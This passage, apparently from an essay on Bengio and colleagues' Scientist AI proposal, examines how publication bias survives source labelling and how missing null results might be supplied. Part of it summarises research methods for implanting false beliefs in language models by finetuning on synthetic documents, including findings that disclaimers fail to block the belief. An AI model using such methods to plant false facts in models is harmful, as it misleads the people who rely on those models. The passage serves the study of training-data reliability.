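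In the second stage, the truth of each claim becomes a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which may help to explain why someone made the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations for a record, and it must always include the truth of the claim among them. The predictor then gives each proposed statement a probability. If the truth of the claim were the only explanation under consideration, the predictor would calculate

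P(source makes the claim) = P(true) × P(source makes it | true) + P(false) × P(source makes it | false)

Each record of a claim therefore influences the predictor's estimate of whether the claim is true, even if nothing in the dataset settles the matter. (A proper scoring rule alone couldn't do this, because it needs a known outcome to score.)

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior

P(y | x, D)

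which is the probability of a statement y given the context x of the question and the whole dataset D. It starts from a broad prior, for example one that favours causal models of the world with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at this posterior, but they don't settle on a particular one. A user could then ask in one form whether a drug works, and in another whether a journal will report that it works.

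### An abstract after rewriting

Suppose an abstract describes the small study from the earlier example, which had 50 people per group and reported an effect of 0.50. The table shows how the software might rewrite the abstract.

| Sentence in the abstract | Record in the dataset | Latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| We randomly assigned 100 patients to drug D or placebo. | Team T stated in Journal J in March 2015 that it had randomly assigned 100 patients to drug D or placebo. | Team T assigned the patients this way. |
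| Drug D reduced symptoms more than placebo (effect size 0.50, p = 0.01). | Team T stated in Journal J in March 2015 that drug D had an effect size of 0.50 in its trial. | The effect size in this trial was 0.50. |
| Drug D is an effective treatment for depression. | Team T stated in Journal J in March 2015 that drug D is an effective treatment for depression. | Drug D is an effective treatment for depression. |

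The three latent variables can have very different probabilities. Team T may have run its trial as described and measured an effect of 0.50, although the drug's true effect is 0.20. The predictor could then be almost sure of the first two statements and much less sure of the third. If the team also released its patients' data and someone recalculated the effect size, the result could enter the dataset as a factual observation.

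The Explainer may also propose latent variables that would account for selection, for instance that Team T measured several outcomes and reported the best one, or that Journal J rarely prints negative results. But the design requires only a variable for the truth of the claim itself, so whether the predictor considers the others depends on what the Explainer has learned to propose.

Recent language models can already handle explicitly attributed beliefs fairly well. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models. When the belief belonged to a third person ("Mary believes that..."), newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for older models. The newer models did much worse with the user's own beliefs. They were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false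 belief than a true one, because they corrected the user instead. Communication acts use the third-person form, which the models handle better.

### Why explaining might beat imitating

A predictor could be trained on data in this format and still learn only who tends to say what. Bengio and colleagues assume that, given enough data, the best explanations of the dataset will give facts a central role. Their main reason is that people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world and their claims come from their beliefs, so a model that includes the fact should predict the claims better than one that leaves each claim unexplained. One fact about a compound can also explain what chemists write about it in many papers and languages, whereas a model of who says what needs a separate account of each context. Facts also constrain each other in a way that records of claims don't, since a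 compound cannot both have a property and lack it, but it can be true that one chemist said it does and another said it doesn't.

This is the earlier argument about one fact behind many documents, except that here the design forces the predictor to have a variable for the fact. Selection weakens the argument as before. If a journal prints no negative results, its policy alone explains the verdicts it prints, and the variable helps predict only other documents, such as replications.

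A second assumption is that a variable means what its wording says. The variable "drug D is an effective treatment" could come to mean "experts accept drug D as an effective treatment", since nothing in its wording prevents this. Bengio and colleagues reply that the variable has to fit with paraphrases, measurements, logical consequences and contradictory claims from many sources, and that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit them badly. This is plausible for claims with plenty of evidence. But where the expert consensus is usually right, a variable that tracks it also fits nearly all of this evidence, and the claims on which the consensus is wrong are likely to be those with the fewest measurements to contradict it.

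Bengio and colleagues say that both assumptions need testing. They suggest asking pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask if a claim is true or if someone made it, and checking whether the answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase. They also acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (described in the section on trained reporters), because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

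### One attempt or twenty

Correct attribution doesn't correct for results that nobody reported. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and tests support true claims 80% of the time and false claims 5% of the time. A team runs one test, gets a positive result and publishes it. The probability that the claim is true rises to

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

Now suppose that the team runs 20 tests and publishes a single article if at least one of them is positive. A true claim is almost certain to produce a positive result in 20 tests. A false claim produces one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A reader who knows this, and learns only that at least one test was positive, should conclude

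0.5 × 1.00 / (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 61%

With five attempts the answer would be 82%, and with 100 it would be barely above 50%.

Contextualization could turn the article from the single test and the article from the 20 tests into the same record, with the same team, journal and date. The record is true in both cases, because the team did get the result it reports. The entire difference between 94% and 61% comes from tests that aren't in the record.

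Knowing the number of attempts isn't enough either. Suppose that 20 teams each run one test, that journals print every positive result and no negative ones, and that only one article appears. The reader can then infer 19 negative results, and the probability that the claim is true falls to about two in a trillion. So the same published record can justify 94%, 61% or practically zero, depending on how many tests were run and what happened to the unpublished ones. A predictor therefore needs to model what gets left out of the record as well as who said what.

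The design could accommodate such a model by adding the number of attempts as another latent variable. Suppose a predictor initially assigns equal probability to one attempt and 20 attempts, and models the team as publishing a single article if any attempt works. Given the article, it would assign the claim a 72% probability and raise its probability of 20 attempts from 50% to 66%, since 20 attempts are more likely to lead to a positive article.

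Bengio and colleagues expect the metadata to let the predictor weight sources by their reliability, but weighting by reliability doesn't model omission. The team in the example is perfectly reliable about the result it reports. The predictor needs to learn which results Journal J leaves out, and it can do so only if other documents, such as registry entries, mention some of the missing tests. The venue and date then become very useful, because they show where to correct for the omissions. The date matters because journals' habits change, as Turner and colleagues found when they compared older and newer antidepressants.

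The design also has difficulty accounting for how its own dataset was selected. An article's publication is an event in the causal model, and the trial's result can be one of its causes, so the predictor can in principle represent an editor who rejects negative results. But separate variables determine which statements enter the dataset, and Bengio and colleagues treat these as exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the causal model influences them. The dataset also contains only statements that turned out true, so it doesn't record the absence of an article. To learn from the absence, the predictor would have to know whether the dataset would have included the article if it existed. If developers collect the pages that people link to most, and people link to striking results, then the results influence what enters the dataset, and the model can't represent that influence.

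### Limits of the design

The paper sets out what contextualization has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Some of the decisions look hard, such as how the software should classify a published trial result. Bengio and colleagues list observations from medical studies among the factual data, but most ordinary sources default to communication acts. Marking the result as a factual observation wouldn't correct for selective publication. All 37 of the antidepressant articles that accurately reported successful trials could enter as facts, and the data would still lack the unpublished trials.

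Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody chose the data to steer what happens once people use the predictor. They think such a choice would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. Publication bias doesn't break this rule, because editors don't choose papers to influence a future network, but it still repeatedly pushes the data in the same direction.

The data must also be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it eventually reveals everything about the causal structure of the world that observable statements could reveal. But a statement counts as observable only if it has some chance of entering the dataset or follows from statements that do. A drug trial result that will never leave a company's files has no chance of entering the dataset, so the data can be fully informative in this sense and still not determine how well the drug works.

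In that case, the predictor's answer depends on its prior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its posterior faithfully, but they note that the posterior can be wrong when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. In the example with 20 attempts, an honest predictor would answer 94% if its prior assumed that every article describes the only attempt.

Their arguments for accuracy also apply only in the limit of plentiful data and computation, and the paper contains no experiments. They don't want to start from an existing language model, but they suggest that finetuning one on contextualized data could give early evidence. The synthetic literature from the previous section would be a good first test of whether the predictor models omission or only attribution.

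### Source labels in pre-training

Researchers have tried a much simpler kind of labelling at scale. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, so the finished model also works without labels. The purpose was to make training more efficient, not to separate facts from claims.

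The benefit depends on how specific the label is. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels, such as full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, made models learn faster, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Using both the address and the quality score brought no lasting gain over using just one. For published research, this suggests that naming the journal and year would help more than a general tag such as "scientific article", but average performance on general benchmarks is limited evidence for that.

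Training with labels can also make a model worse at interpreting unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on documents generated from artificial grammars, with known hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short piece of text. This makes sense, because a network that always sees the label is under less pressure to learn to work without it. A network that always saw the journal's name in training might likewise be poor at recognising a selective source from a few unlabelled sentences.

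Labelling a document's source does not by itself make a network more likely to learn one estimate of the fact for all genres than separate rules for predicting each genre, because knowing the source helps with either.

### Documents marked as false

Some experiments have tested more directly whether a label changes what a model comes to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply training can implant a false fact, using 24 false facts that ranged from believable to absurd. One was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval, when in reality the approval was controversial and the drug later left the market. Another, at the absurd end, was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

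For each fact, a language model wrote varied documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model came to use most of the false facts in practical tasks and rough calculations, and usually defended them when another model argued against them for four turns. For all but the least plausible facts, its internal representations of the claims also resembled those of true statements. Training on one-sided documents can therefore change what a probe finds as well as what the model writes.

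Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, the disclaimer also listed which parts of the document were false. Both disclaimers weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model understood the disclaimers, since it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy, but it didn't apply this understanding to what it learned from them.

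Only one kind of label reliably kept the model from believing the false facts after training. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When the instruction was absent, the trained model no longer believed them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction before documents also helped, but less.

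In a further test, the researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining how this method implants false facts. The method worked just as well afterwards. If the result carries over to publication bias, a network trained on a lot of text about selective journals could still learn those journals' conclusions as fact.

These results give reason to doubt labels, but they don't refute Scientist AI, which changes the training objective as well as the text. The experiments also started with a finished assistant and added a kind of disclaimer that was probably rare in its earlier training data. In the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, other training text showed which tag was reliable, and the model learned to absorb less from text with the unreliable tag.

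Models can learn what a label means if they see it used consistently. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that uses a label to make models believe false claims. It finetunes a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, each beginning with its fact inside a tag for facts, so that the model will treat any new claim in that tag as something it already knows. The results came close to those of finetuning on a single fact in some tests and fell short in others, but belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew. This is encouraging for contextualization, which would use its labels across an entire dataset. But a model may believe whatever carries the right tag, so a claim that the software wrongly marked as a factual observation could do more harm than an unmarked one.

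Making a model disregard a labelled source in its prompt is harder. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources for a summary, one reliable and one unreliable, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. None of the models always did so. When the sources were Wikipedia and fan fiction, the fan fiction influenced 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 53% of those by OpenAI's o3. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the test suggests that developers shouldn't rely on labels in the prompt as a substitute for training.

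### Adding the missing results

Labels can prevent a predictor from mistaking a claim for a fact, but they can't supply results that are absent from the text. For that, developers have to add null results or registry data. The table shows how differently the two remedies work for the antidepressant trials. It is based on Turner and colleagues' counts and the assumption that the text about these drugs consists only of verdicts on the 74 trials.

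| What the developers do | Verdicts in the text | Share that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the 51 articles as they are | 51 | 94% |
| Label each article as a claim by its authors | 51 | 94% |
| Add accurate reports of the 23 unpublished trials | 74 | 66% |
| Add the FDA's verdicts on all 74 trials, without linking them to the articles | 125 | 69% |
| Add the FDA's verdicts and use them in place of the articles' | 74 | 51% |

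Labelling leaves the share of positive verdicts at 94%. It lets the predictor doubt some of them, but the articles contain little evidence for doing so, since most of the misleading ones omit the original outcome. Adding the unpublished trials fills the gap in the record but doesn't correct the misleading articles, so the share falls only to 66%. Adding the FDA's verdicts can fix both problems, but the predictor has to match each article to the review of the same trial. Otherwise it counts many trials twice, and treats a disputed trial as one success and one failure. Labels that include a trial's registration number would allow this matching, so labelling and adding the FDA's verdicts work better together.

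Lee argues for publishing more failures partly so that models can learn from them. The most relevant evidence he cites comes from chemistry, where Toniato and colleagues improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes by adding failed reactions to its training data. This shows that a model can learn from negative results, but not that training on them would also make a model more accurate about fields where failures remain unpublished.

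Not every added failure would help. Lee distinguishes well-designed studies that find no effect from studies that failed because of poor methods, and from cases where nobody can tell which happened. A trial too small to detect a real benefit has poor methods, but an unlabelled report of it would look like evidence that the treatment doesn't work. Developers who added only such failures could replace a bias towards treatments with a bias against them. Lee proposes to test whether models forecast trial results better when each failure comes with an analysis of its cause, but he has not run the experiment.

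The supply of null results is also limited. Lee cites work by Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments in the United States. Developers can't add reports that nobody wrote, but they can add registry entries showing that the studies took place. Even an entry without results helps. In the example of the team that publishes one article if any of its 20 tests succeeds, a list of the 20 tests would lower a careful reader's confidence in the claim from 94% to 61%. A list with results would nearly settle whether the claim is true, since a true claim would produce about 16 positive tests and a false one about one.
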